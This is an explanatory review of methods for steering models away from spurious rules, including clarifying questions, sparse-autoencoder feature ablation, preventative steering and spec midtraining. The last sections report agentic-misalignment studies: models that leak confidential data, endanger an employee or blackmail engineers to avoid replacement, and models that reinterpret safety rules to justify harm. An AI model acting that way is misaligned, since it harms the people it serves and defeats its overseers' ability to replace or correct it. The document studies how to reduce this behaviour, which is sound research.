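The same heads can be reweighted to suit people who want different things. Reweighting them with examples of harmless responses raised accuracy on harmlessness from 50.9% to 57.7% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 66.3% to 64.2%. Fine-tuning on harmlessness raised accuracy on harmlessness to 73.3% but lowered accuracy on helpfulness to 32.1%.

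Choosing questions carefully helped much less here than it did for DivDis. After 40 answers, overall accuracy on RewardBench was 89.8% with questions about the most uncertain pairs and 88.8% with random questions. After one answer, random questions gave slightly higher accuracy. This is probably because almost any question will divide 100 heads, so few random questions are wasted.

Reweighting cannot recover a rule that the heads do not cover. On four datasets that changed in other ways between training and use, including satellite images and online comments, reweighting did no better than weighting the heads equally. Training does not explicitly encourage these heads to differ, and selecting from an ordinary ensemble had barely helped on Waterbirds either. When the correlation is complete, a developer will probably need to make the heads more diverse before reweighting them.

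### Asking in words

A label resolves a disagreement about one input, but a language model can ask directly about the rule, for example whether to sort photographs by animal or by landscape. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, choose such questions by first generating possible solutions:

1. The model writes a set of varied solutions that all fit the instructions so far.
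2. It writes several candidate questions.
3. It works out how each solution would answer each question.
4. It asks the person the question that divides the solutions most evenly, and adds the answer to the instructions.

The expected information from a question, in bits, is $-\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a$, where $p_a$ is the share of solutions that give answer $a$. For 20 equally likely solutions, a yes-or-no question that splits them 10 to 10 provides 1 bit, while one that splits them 19 to 1 provides 0.29 bits.

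In a guessing game about animals, this method identified the right animal in fewer rounds than asking the model directly for a good question. It worked much less well when the researchers weighted each animal by the probability the model gave it. The model gave some animals higher probabilities for reasons unrelated to the right answer. A developer trying to overrule a model's default reading should likewise avoid using that default to choose which questions to ask.

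Kobalczyk and colleagues also tested the method on programming tasks, where each question was a test case for the program. After four answers, the resulting programs were more accurate than when the model wrote its questions without comparing solutions. Questions about what the program should output were more informative than questions about whether a proposed output was right, but they would take a person more effort to answer. The method's advantage was smaller for the more capable models tested, all of which date from 2024 or earlier.

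Language models can often recognize ambiguity, but they rarely ask about it unprompted. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models correctly flagged 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. They also flagged many clear questions, so part of this success came from a general tendency to call questions ambiguous. When the task was to answer the questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. They asked even less when given relevant passages.

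Newer models behave similarly. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) removed the goal, and sometimes some of the details, from complete requests made by users of a commercial assistant. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro responded to fewer than 11% of these vague requests with a question. The table shows how two interventions changed the behavior of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B.

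| Version of the model | Asks when the goal is missing | Asks when goal and details are missing | Asks when the request is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Prompt encouraging questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Trained to ask | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The prompt made the model ask about complete requests almost as often as vague ones, which would irritate users without resolving much. In the training method, another language model proposes several questions at each point in a conversation. The method rewards each question for the missing information it recovers and for how complete the eventual answer is likely to be. The model then learns to prefer the questions with higher rewards at that point.

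These results come from a simulated user who always cooperates and answers any relevant question truthfully, so Zhang and colleagues treat them as an upper limit. The trained model also asked about only 16.3% of ambiguous questions from a different dataset, up from 1.1%. Another difficulty is that a request can be ambiguous to one person but clear to another (*Let Me Clarify*, 2026).

### Asking for the reason

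When a developer has no input on which the candidate rules disagree, people can still help by explaining their choices on the training examples. With the digit-and-vehicle heat maps, a person can point to the part of the image that matters, and maps for six more randomly chosen images separated the heads as clearly as the first did. Lee and colleagues suggest automating the comparison with datasets in which people have already outlined the objects. The approach suits rules that depend on different parts of the image, but it would not separate color from shape in a colored digit, because both occupy the same pixels.

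A person can also give the reason for a preference in words. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for a simulated robot that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each task, the larger cube always had the same color, so "prefer the larger cube" and "prefer the red cube" both fit every comparison. Each preference came with the reason "the cube is larger".

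The method converts the reason into a direction in the reward model's internal space, then splits the representation of each robot movement into a part along that direction and a remainder. Training requires the part along the direction to account for the preference, and pushes the remainder to contribute equally to both movements' scores.

The researchers trained the reward model on two tasks together and tested it after swapping the colors. Adding reasons to the preferences raised the share of pairs it ranked correctly from 60% to 82% for picking up a cube and from 82% to 94% for placing one. Even when only a quarter of the preferences had reasons, accuracy on picking up was 78%.

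The reasons alone probably did not resolve the ambiguity. The larger cube was red in the picking task and blue in the placing task, so no single color matched "larger" in both. With only one task, the network could have represented color along the direction for "the cube is larger" with an equally low training loss. In addition, a program wrote all the reasons, whereas real people may give vague reasons or misreport what influenced them. Hwang and colleagues did not test this.

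### Getting the right answer in time

A disambiguating input helps only if someone labels it before the model's mistake does harm. Tamkin and colleagues note that active learning cannot request labels for examples missing from the pool. A hospital with an archive of untreated patients' X-rays can find out whether a classifier detects the disease or the drain used to treat it before using the classifier on anyone. If such images arrive only after the classifier is in use, the hospital may not find out until it has missed a diagnosis.

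A developer can reduce this risk by building inputs in advance on which the candidate rules disagree, as in a conflict test, or by running several heads after deployment and sending their disagreements to a person. At a mix rate of 0.1, two accurate heads would disagree on one case in ten, and the developer could stop sending cases once the person's answers had identified the right head. This works for a classifier that can wait for an answer, but an agent would have to stop mid-task to ask for help.

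The person also has to know the answer. Almost anyone can label a cow on a beach, but a doctor may need a second scan to tell whether a faint shadow is a collapsed lung. Kobalczyk and colleagues assume that every answer is truthful and treat "I don't know" as random noise. But the inputs that divide the candidate rules may also be the ones people find hardest to label. People who mislabel 10% of ordinary inputs could then mislabel far more of these, and at an error rate of 50% even a hundred labels would not help the developer choose between the rules.

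## Removing the features behind the unwanted rule

People who cannot label an unfamiliar input may still know what a model should base its answers on. For example, someone might not know whether a short biography describes a nurse or a professor, but know that the subject's gender should not decide the answer. A developer can find the internal features that drive a classifier's answers, ask people which ones are relevant to the task, and remove the rest. This does not require any inputs on which the candidate rules disagree.

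### Sparse autoencoder features and ablation

At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as long lists of numbers, its activations. A single number in such a list rarely has a meaning that people can name. A *sparse autoencoder* is an auxiliary network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few *features*. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and many of them match a recognizable concept, such as words associated with women. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation $x$ as

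$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the feature is active, $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training minimizes the squared size of the error plus a penalty on the total activity of the features, so most features are inactive on any given input. Marks and colleagues' autoencoders had 64 times as many features as there were numbers in the activation. The errors still accounted for 1–15% of the variation in the activations.

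*Ablating* a feature means setting $f_i(x)$ to zero. This subtracts $f_i(x)\,v_i$ from the activation and leaves everything else in place, including the error. If a linear classifier with weights $w$ takes the activation directly as input, its score falls by $f_i(x)\,(v_i \cdot w)$. For example, suppose a feature for female pronouns has an activity of 3 on some biography, and $v_i \cdot w$ is 0.5 for the "nurse" score. Ablating the feature then lowers that score by 1.5.

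### SHIFT step by step

Marks and colleagues used ablation in a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They tested it on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies, using a training set that contained only male professors, labeled 0, and female nurses, labeled 1. "Sort by profession" and "sort by gender" therefore both fit every example. The classifier was a linear one that read the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. SHIFT has four steps:

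1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss on its training examples would change if each feature were set to zero, and keep the features with large effects. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so the method estimates the effects from gradients. It kept 67 features.
2. Ask a person to judge whether each feature is relevant to the task. The person sees passages of general text in which the feature is most active, and the words whose probability changes most when the feature is ablated. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.
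3. Ablate the irrelevant features.
4. If accuracy on the intended task has suffered, train the classifier further on the same ambiguous data, with those features still ablated.

The researchers then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A perfect profession classifier would score 50% on gender in this set. The two rules give opposite answers on the mismatched biographies (female professors and male nurses), so the share of these that a classifier sorts by profession equals its profession accuracy minus its gender accuracy, plus 50 percentage points. The last column of the table gives this share.

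| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Mismatched biographies sorted by profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 24.5% |
| After SHIFT, no retraining | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 84.5% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 93.6% |

The original classifier sorted about three-quarters of the mismatched biographies by gender. After SHIFT and retraining, its average accuracy on profession matched that of a classifier trained on balanced data, and its accuracy on the worst group was only 2.9 points lower. Most of the improvement came from the ablation itself.

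SHIFT depends on units that people can interpret. When Marks and colleagues tried the same procedure with individual neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and abandoned the attempt. They then used the balanced data to find the 55 neurons that contributed most to accuracy on gender, but ablating those neurons raised worst-group accuracy only to 41.5%. An alternative method, which lets the classifier see only how closely a text matches a set of named concepts, reached 67.7%.

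### Where the missing information comes from

The training labels fit both rules, so SHIFT relied on a person to judge what each feature meant and choose the gender-related ones for removal. The researchers used additional unlabeled text to interpret the features, but no new labels or biographies.

A developer who wanted to classify gender could start from the same 67 features and remove the ones about nursing and academic work. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a benchmark based on SHIFT that either ablates gender features to improve accuracy on profession or ablates profession features to improve accuracy on gender.

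Human judgment compared well with using labels to choose the features. Marks and colleagues also ablated the 55 features that contributed most to accuracy on gender in the balanced data. Accuracy on profession was 88.5% with either set ablated, but worst-group accuracy was 62.9% for the features chosen by label and 76.0% for those chosen by people. This evidence comes from one classifier and one pair of professions. The researchers also made the judgments themselves, after selecting the biographies for the ambiguous training set, and knew that gender was the spurious attribute. SHIFT does not require knowing this in advance, but the experiment does not show how well it works for someone who doesn't.

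SHIFT is also a slow way to choose between two rules when mismatched examples are available. Reading 67 features takes far more effort than labeling one male nurse's biography, and DivDis needed only a few such labels to choose between its heads. SHIFT is more useful when the developer has no mismatched examples, or when people can't label them reliably.

### Automated versions and the labels they need

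Reading features by hand is too slow for comparing hundreds of autoencoders. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They first ranked the features by how much each one contributes to a linear probe for a concept. The contribution of feature $i$ is

$$I_i = (v_i \cdot w)\,(\bar f_i^{\,+} - \bar f_i^{\,-})$$

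where $w$ holds the probe's weights and the two averages are the feature's activity on examples with and without the concept. A feature that is equally active on both kinds of example gets a score of zero. The language model then read the passages and words associated with the top features and rated each feature's relation to gender and to profession from 0 to 4.

The researchers compared the model's ratings with their own on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. After they adjusted the prompt, agreement was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. The model tended to miss real connections, rating features 0 for concepts they were related to. If it misses a feature's connection to profession, SHIFT can remove a useful feature.

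Language models have done better at a similar task. In *Less is Enough* (2026), GPT-4o-mini selected features relevant to several tasks. Two people checked 100 of the selected features for each task and confirmed 84–86% of them. The check covered only selected features, so it does not show how many relevant ones the model missed.

The 2024 paper also introduced a faster version with no judge. It trains a probe to predict the spurious attribute and ablates the features that contribute most to that probe. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, adopted this version for a benchmark that covers more than 200 sparse autoencoders. Its score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

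$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{original}}}$$

By this measure, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. Here, 88.5 is the accuracy on the intended attribute after ablation, 61.9 is the accuracy before ablation, and 93.0 is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on that attribute.

The faster version needs labels for the spurious attribute. Gender labels on the original training set don't help, because every woman in it is a nurse and every man is a professor, so training a probe on them would involve the same ambiguity as training the profession classifier. Isolating gender requires labeled examples in which gender and profession vary separately, which a developer facing a complete correlation does not have. The benchmark therefore measures whether an autoencoder has separated two known concepts, not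 whether a person could find the spurious one without labels.

The same problem affects a method for images. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) divides the training images by whether they contain the spurious attribute, then ablates every feature whose average activity is higher in the images with the attribute by more than a set threshold. If the attribute always accompanies one class, this test also selects the features that identify the class. Applied to the biographies, the method would remove the "nursing" feature along with the "female" feature.

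Sparse autoencoders may not be necessary for finding spurious cues. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders initially looked promising for this purpose, but that simple methods without them gave similar results. SAEBench also reports that other methods outperform autoencoders on several of its tasks. For someone following SHIFT's steps, the main reason to use autoencoders is that their features are easier to read.

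### Features that nobody finds

A person can remove only the features that the autoencoder has learned. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tested what happens when many features are missing. They repeated the professor and nurse experiment with autoencoders cut to an eighth of their features. They then fine-tuned the reduced autoencoders on text similar to five example biographies, so that the remaining features would represent that subject better. In both cases, they used balanced labels rather than human judgment to choose which features to ablate.

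| Autoencoders | Classifier retrained? | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut down | no | 80.5% | 68.2% | 48.6% |
| Cut down | yes | 80.0% | 68.8% | 57.1% |
| Cut down, then fine-tuned on similar text | no | 89.6% | 52.2% | 78.8% |
| Cut down, then fine-tuned on similar text | yes | 93.2% | 52.1% | 88.5% |

With the cut-down autoencoders, much of the gender information stayed in the activations, and retraining on the ambiguous data did not reduce the classifier's reliance on it. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on relevant text recovered most of the lost performance. This remedy is practical because it requires only a few examples of the subject, and nobody has to name the spurious attribute first.

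Even a full-sized autoencoder finds only some of the features in a model. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting weights learn partly different sets. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) also allows for one feature in the first set being split across several in the second. A list of features to remove therefore applies only to the autoencoder that produced it.

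Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find more features by combining eight autoencoders. They either trained the autoencoders from different starting weights or trained them in sequence, each on what the earlier ones failed to reproduce. They then ablated the 20 features most related to gender, again chosen with labels, in a classifier based on Pythia-70M. On professors and nurses, the benchmark score was 0.066 for the autoencoders trained in sequence, 0.021 for those trained from different starting weights, and 0.047 for one large autoencoder with the same total number of features. On three other pairs of professions, all the scores were below 0.05.

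These scores are far below the 0.86 that SHIFT would get, although the underlying language model is the same. Gadgil and colleagues removed 20 features from one layer, whereas Marks and colleagues removed 55 from across the network. Gadgil and colleagues also suggest that their first approach found more than 20 near-duplicates of the gender features, so ablating 20 left the others in place. A model may therefore still use an attribute even if ablating a fixed number of features changes little.

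Image classifiers can also spread their evidence across many features. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed single features that responded to informative parts of aircraft photographs. Even suppressing a feature everywhere in the image lowered the score for the correct class by only 0.098 on average, much less than blurring part of the image did.

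### Features that carry more than one concept

Some features respond to both the intended and the spurious attribute. If a feature is active on phrases such as "her nursing career", a person who has to label it "relevant" or "irrelevant" will be partly wrong either way, because ablating it removes evidence about the profession and keeping it leaves evidence about gender.

The penalty that keeps most features inactive can also create misleading features. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for mammals and another for pigs. Every pig is a mammal, so activating both features on the word "pig" is redundant. The autoencoder can reduce its penalty by activating the mammal feature on every mammal except pigs. This is called *feature absorption*. Someone who saw only the mammal feature's strongest examples would probably still label it "mammals". After ablating it, they would wrongly believe that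 they had removed the concept. In the biographies, a general feature for women could likewise fail to activate on some gendered words, which other features would continue to represent.

In SAEBench, most autoencoder designs became worse at removing spurious correlations as the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. The decline persisted when Karvonen and colleagues varied how many features they ablated, so it did not occur only because 20 features are a smaller share of a larger set. They suggest that large autoencoders split concepts into fragments. The exception was the Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow concepts at the same time and generally improved with size. Its advantage appeared in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, but not in the much smaller Pythia-160M. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes another way to train autoencoders that improved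 results on Pythia-160M at every level of sparsity tested.

How much two concepts overlap also depends on the dataset. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) reduces the influence of a spurious feature without autoencoders. The method worked better on Waterbirds than on the celebrity photographs, where the spurious features overlapped more with the others. On a third image dataset, moderate edits improved accuracy on every class, but very strong edits changed which group had the lowest accuracy and eventually corrupted the model.

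### Features that track surface cues

A convincing feature label can also be wrong. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined features that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. Earlier researchers had interpreted such features as representing reasoning itself. But reasoning text also contains words such as "wait" and "let's", so a feature that detects those words would show the same difference.

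Ma and colleagues selected the 100 features with the largest difference in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They inserted a few of each feature's most activating words or phrases into text without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active. Some of these effects were small, but in the main experiments 23–66% of the features showed a large effect.

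The researchers analyzed 248 of the features that passed this test. Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature might be detecting, wrote non-reasoning text that should activate it, and paraphrased reasoning text in ways that should not activate it. It classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning features. The criteria were strict, since a genuine feature had to pass both kinds of test. Ma and colleagues also note that a model could represent reasoning through many features together.

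Their theory explains why the sparsity penalty favors surface cues. Suppose a reasoning passage produces a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", with strength 1 in one direction, plus a varied component with a total length of about 1, spread evenly over 100 other directions. Each of those then has a typical strength of 0.1. In this simplified model, a penalty that reduces every strength by 0.2, and sets anything smaller than that to zero, leaves the cue at 0.8 and keeps at most 5.4% of the varied component's energy (its squared length). The autoencoder therefore keeps the cue and loses most of the reasoning, even if it has a suitable direction for every part.

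"Detects reasoning" and "detects the word *wait*" both fit the feature's strongest examples, so judging a feature from such examples can fail in the same way as training on ambiguous labels. A similar remedy applies. Before relying on a feature's description, the developer can test the feature on text that contains only the cue and on text that contains only the concept. The gender example is relatively favorable to SHIFT because pronouns and other gendered words are surface cues. A rule that depends less on particular words, such as one based on whether a statement is honest, would be harder to find this way.

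### When another unwanted rule takes over

Removing the unwanted rule does not single out the intended one if more than two rules fit the training data. Suppose every nurse's biography in the training set is also short, and every professor's is long. After a developer ablates the gender features, the classifier can still rely on length. If the developer then retrains it on the same data, length will predict the labels as well as profession does, and the classifier may learn whichever cue is easier.

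The biographies of professors and nurses do not test this risk well, because the researchers measured only two attributes and ablated the features for one. The four-picture collages that Lee and colleagues used to test DivDis would be a harder case, because all four pictures predict the label. An edit that removes only the handwritten digit leaves three rules that still fit the training data.

SHIFT offers some protection, because the person judges every influential feature and can remove several spurious cues at once. But the list of 67 features describes the classifier before the edit. Retraining can increase the influence of features that were too weak to make the list, so a developer should repeat the first two steps on the retrained classifier. Marks and colleagues report only one round. The developer can also run a conflict test that varies the remaining candidate cues, if they can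 build the examples.

### Preventative steering

A developer can also intervene during training to keep the unwanted feature from becoming part of the model's behavior. One method, *concept ablation fine-tuning*, removes chosen concepts from the activations during training. *Preventative steering* instead adds the unwanted direction. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in their work on *persona vectors*, which are directions in a model's activations for traits such as sycophancy. Tang, Murillo and colleagues explain in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) that the optimizer does not need to encode the trait in the model's weights because it is supplied from outside.

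*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes how to build and use such a vector:

1. Write five pairs of prompts, one of each pair meant to elicit the trait and the other to suppress it.
2. Generate responses to both, and average the activations at one layer over the words of each response.
3. Subtract the average for the suppressing prompt from the average for the eliciting prompt, and average the five differences to get the vector $v$.
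4. During fine-tuning, replace each activation $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.
5. Remove the vector before using the model.

A simple model shows why adding a trait during training can keep the weights from learning it. Suppose the fine-tuning data reward a shift of size $s$ along $v$. The vector supplies $\alpha$, and the weights learn a further shift $\delta$. If the loss is $(s - \alpha - \delta)^2$, training moves $\delta$ toward $s - \alpha$. When $s$ is 3, the weights learn a shift of 3 if $\alpha$ is 0, 1 if $\alpha$ is 2, and nothing if $\alpha$ is 3. Removing the vector after training leaves only $\delta$. Subtracting the vector during training would make the weights learn a larger shift to compensate.

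This explanation requires that fine-tuning act partly by moving activations in a consistent direction. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) provides some support. It reports that training a single added vector instead of the model's weights, on tasks such as learning to prefer risky choices, produced the same kind of generalization as fine-tuning. The paper suggests that both methods find a representation of the concept that the model already has.

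*Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the explanation more directly, with a vector that points from a model's own answers toward the reference answers. Training without the vector clearly moved the model's activations in the vector's direction. When the vector was present during training, the change in activations was almost unrelated to it (a cosine of about −0.05, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). Adding the vector during training improved results for every combination of model and dataset, but adding it to an ordinarily fine-tuned model at inference made results worse for every combination. The vector mostly represented style and format, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show that it works for harmful traits.

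Tang and colleagues tested preventative steering on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, the fine-tuned models expressed the trait at rates of 89–100%. The table shows the rates at the highest steering strength tested and the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the HarmBench safety benchmark.

| Trait | Model | Trait expression with steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, without → with steering |
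|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Steering reduced the trait in every case, but most of the models still expressed it most of the time. Tang and colleagues used strengths only up to 3. A stronger vector might have suppressed the traits further, since *Inoculation Adapters* found that a strength of 5 worked better than 1. However, the simple model suggests that too strong a vector would teach the weights the opposite trait.

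The training examples in this experiment openly displayed the unwanted trait, and the researchers did not measure whether the models also learned an intended rule that fit the same examples. The results therefore show that steering can weaken a trait, but not that it can make a model learn one of two completely correlated rules instead of the other. For that, the developer has to name the unwanted rule and write prompts that elicit it without the intended one. Developers can use SHIFT to discover a cue that nobody suspected, but preventative steering works only on a cue they have already identified. Researchers have tried related interventions on agents, including direct edits to their networks and gradient routing, which controls which parts of a network learn from which examples.

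### Side effects on related behavior

An edit can reduce an unwanted trait and also change other behavior. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the hallucination vector affected refusal of harmful requests much more than it affected hallucination. It made the models safer on HarmBench, possibly by counteracting a loss of refusal caused by fine-tuning on the hallucination data. But the sycophancy vector made Llama more likely to comply with harmful requests on the same benchmark.

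Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied by only a few points while refusal changed sharply, so testing general ability would not have revealed these changes. Results also differed across safety benchmarks. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with sycophancy steering, the HarmBench result did not change, the result on a second benchmark improved, and compliance with unsafe requests on a third rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the drops on HarmBench with hallucination steering are too large and consistent to dismiss.

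A model can pass a safety test closely related to the edit and still have become less safe. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models during use to stop them from refusing harmless requests. The models kept their general abilities and still refused ordinary harmful requests, but they became substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

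## Teaching the intended reading before or during fine-tuning

Ablation and steering change the features a model uses. Developers can also teach the model the intended rule before training on the ambiguous examples, if they can describe that rule in words. If they can describe the unwanted behavior, they can instead change the prompts that accompany the examples. Both approaches are meant to make the intended rule a more plausible explanation than the spurious one for data that fit both.

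### How a prior breaks a tie

Bayes' rule shows what a prior contributes. Let $I$ be the hypothesis that the intended rule produced the labels, $S$ the hypothesis that the spurious rule did, and $D$ the training data. Then

$$\frac{P(I \mid D)}{P(S \mid D)} = \frac{P(I)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(D \mid I)}{P(D \mid S)}$$

When the correlation is complete, both rules predict every label equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the data don't change the odds. Suppose a learner starts with odds of 1 to 4 for sorting by animal over sorting by landscape. After a million photographs of cows on pasture and camels on sand, the odds are still 1 to 4. If training on documents first raises the odds to 9 to 1, the animal rule still has a probability of 90% after the same photographs.

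The ambiguous examples still rule out hypotheses that don't fit them, such as sorting by time of day. When two rules fit equally well, the prior decides between them, but very little contrary evidence can outweigh it. Suppose one label in ten is wrong, and the training set includes a cow on sand labeled "camel". That example is nine times as likely under the landscape rule as under the animal rule, so it reduces odds of 9 to 1 for the animal rule to even, and a second such example makes them 9 to 1 for the landscape rule.

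Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that this calculation is a useful guide to how language models generalize, although gradient descent does not carry it out. On their account, a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer, and documents that describe the Assistant are evidence too. In one experiment they cite, a model was trained on paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model responded in German, although it had seen no demonstrations. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how complete the account is.

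A developer can change two terms in the formula. Training on documents before fine-tuning changes the prior odds, and rewriting the prompts in the fine-tuning data changes how strongly each example favors one hypothesis.

### Model spec midtraining

Some AI companies publish a *model spec* or constitution, a document that describes how they want their models to behave. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, use such a document to set a model's prior:

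1. Write a spec that states the intended behavior and the reasons for it.
2. Generate a large and varied set of documents that discuss the spec.
3. Train the model on these documents, normally after pretraining and before it has learned to act as an assistant.
4. Fine-tune it on chats that demonstrate the intended behavior.

Li and colleagues tested whether the documents can settle an ambiguity by fine-tuning models on chats that expressed preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These preferences fit a general liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value at all. The researchers wrote one spec that attributed the preferences to affordability and another that attributed them to pro-American values. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about one spec, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese data.

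The two models generalized differently. The first preferred cheaper items in areas absent from the fine-tuning data, including art, transportation and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents and general instruction data, but not the cheese data, showed the intended values less strongly.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as the released materials allowed, on six models. They point out that documents praising American values could make a model more pro-American without any help from the cheese data. To separate this spillover from an effect on how the model interprets the cheese data, they trained models with and without each ingredient. Let $T(m, f)$ be a model's score on the value, where $m$ is 1 if it was trained on the documents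 and $f$ is 1 if it was trained on the cheese data. The quantity of interest is

$$\big[\,T(1,1) - T(0,1)\,\big] - \big[\,T(1,0) - T(0,0)\,\big]$$

This is positive if the documents have a larger effect when the cheese data follow them. Of twelve comparisons (six models and two values), it was clearly positive in six, marginally so in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. Llama had the largest effect for American values, 0.16, and none for affordability. Each result comes from one training run, but together they suggest that the documents do influence how a model generalizes from ambiguous data, and that the size of this influence varies a lot between models.

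### From chats to unfamiliar situations

Li and colleagues also tested the method on *agentic misalignment*, in which a model takes harmful actions to preserve itself or protect its goals. In the test, a model that handles a company's email discovers that it may be replaced, and it can leak confidential data or endanger an employee. The spec explained why fear of termination can distort judgment and why harmful means are hard to justify with limited knowledge. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, with no tools and no threat of replacement.

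The main baseline was the fine-tuning stage of *deliberative alignment*, which trains a model on answers that include written reasoning about the spec. The table shows the share of tests in which models misbehaved. The figures in parentheses are from Baines and colleagues, who reran the test on the models Li and colleagues released.

| Model | Before this training | Fine-tuning with reasoning | Documents, then fine-tuning with reasoning |
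|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% (67%) | 48% (48%) | 5% (3%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% (51%) | 14% (14%) | 7% (11%) |

The documents greatly reduced misbehavior in Qwen2.5. In Qwen3, fine-tuning alone had already removed most of it, and the documents lowered the rate only from 14% to 11% in the repeated test. On both models, the documents followed by fine-tuning without written reasoning worked better than fine-tuning with written reasoning.

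Li and colleagues then varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 1/40 as much fine-tuning data to reach the same misalignment rate. Qwen3 needed about 1/60 as much if the examples had no reasoning and 1/10 as much if they did. These ratios count only the fine-tuning data, not the documents.

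At the largest amounts of data, Qwen3 did about as well with reasoning examples alone as with documents added. Both versions showed close to zero misalignment, so the test could no longer distinguish them. The documents may matter less when a developer can fine-tune on many reasoning examples, but a harder test would be needed to find out.

The content of the spec also matters. Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added explanations of the values behind them, and the third split them into many subrules and was as long as the second. Both additions reduced misalignment, but their effects differed more on *policy misuse*, where a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. With Qwen2.5, policy misuse fell from 20% under the rules alone to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. With Qwen3, the figures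 were 6%, 2% and 0%. A rule with no stated purpose is itself ambiguous, because a model can follow its wording in a way the developer never intended.

### Results on commercial models

Anthropic has used similar documents to train Claude. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) investigates why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests. It concludes that safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, so in an unfamiliar setting the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about AI characters in dramatic stories. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of these tests when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, which fits this explanation.

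To change those expectations, they trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement in alignment persisted through later reinforcement learning.

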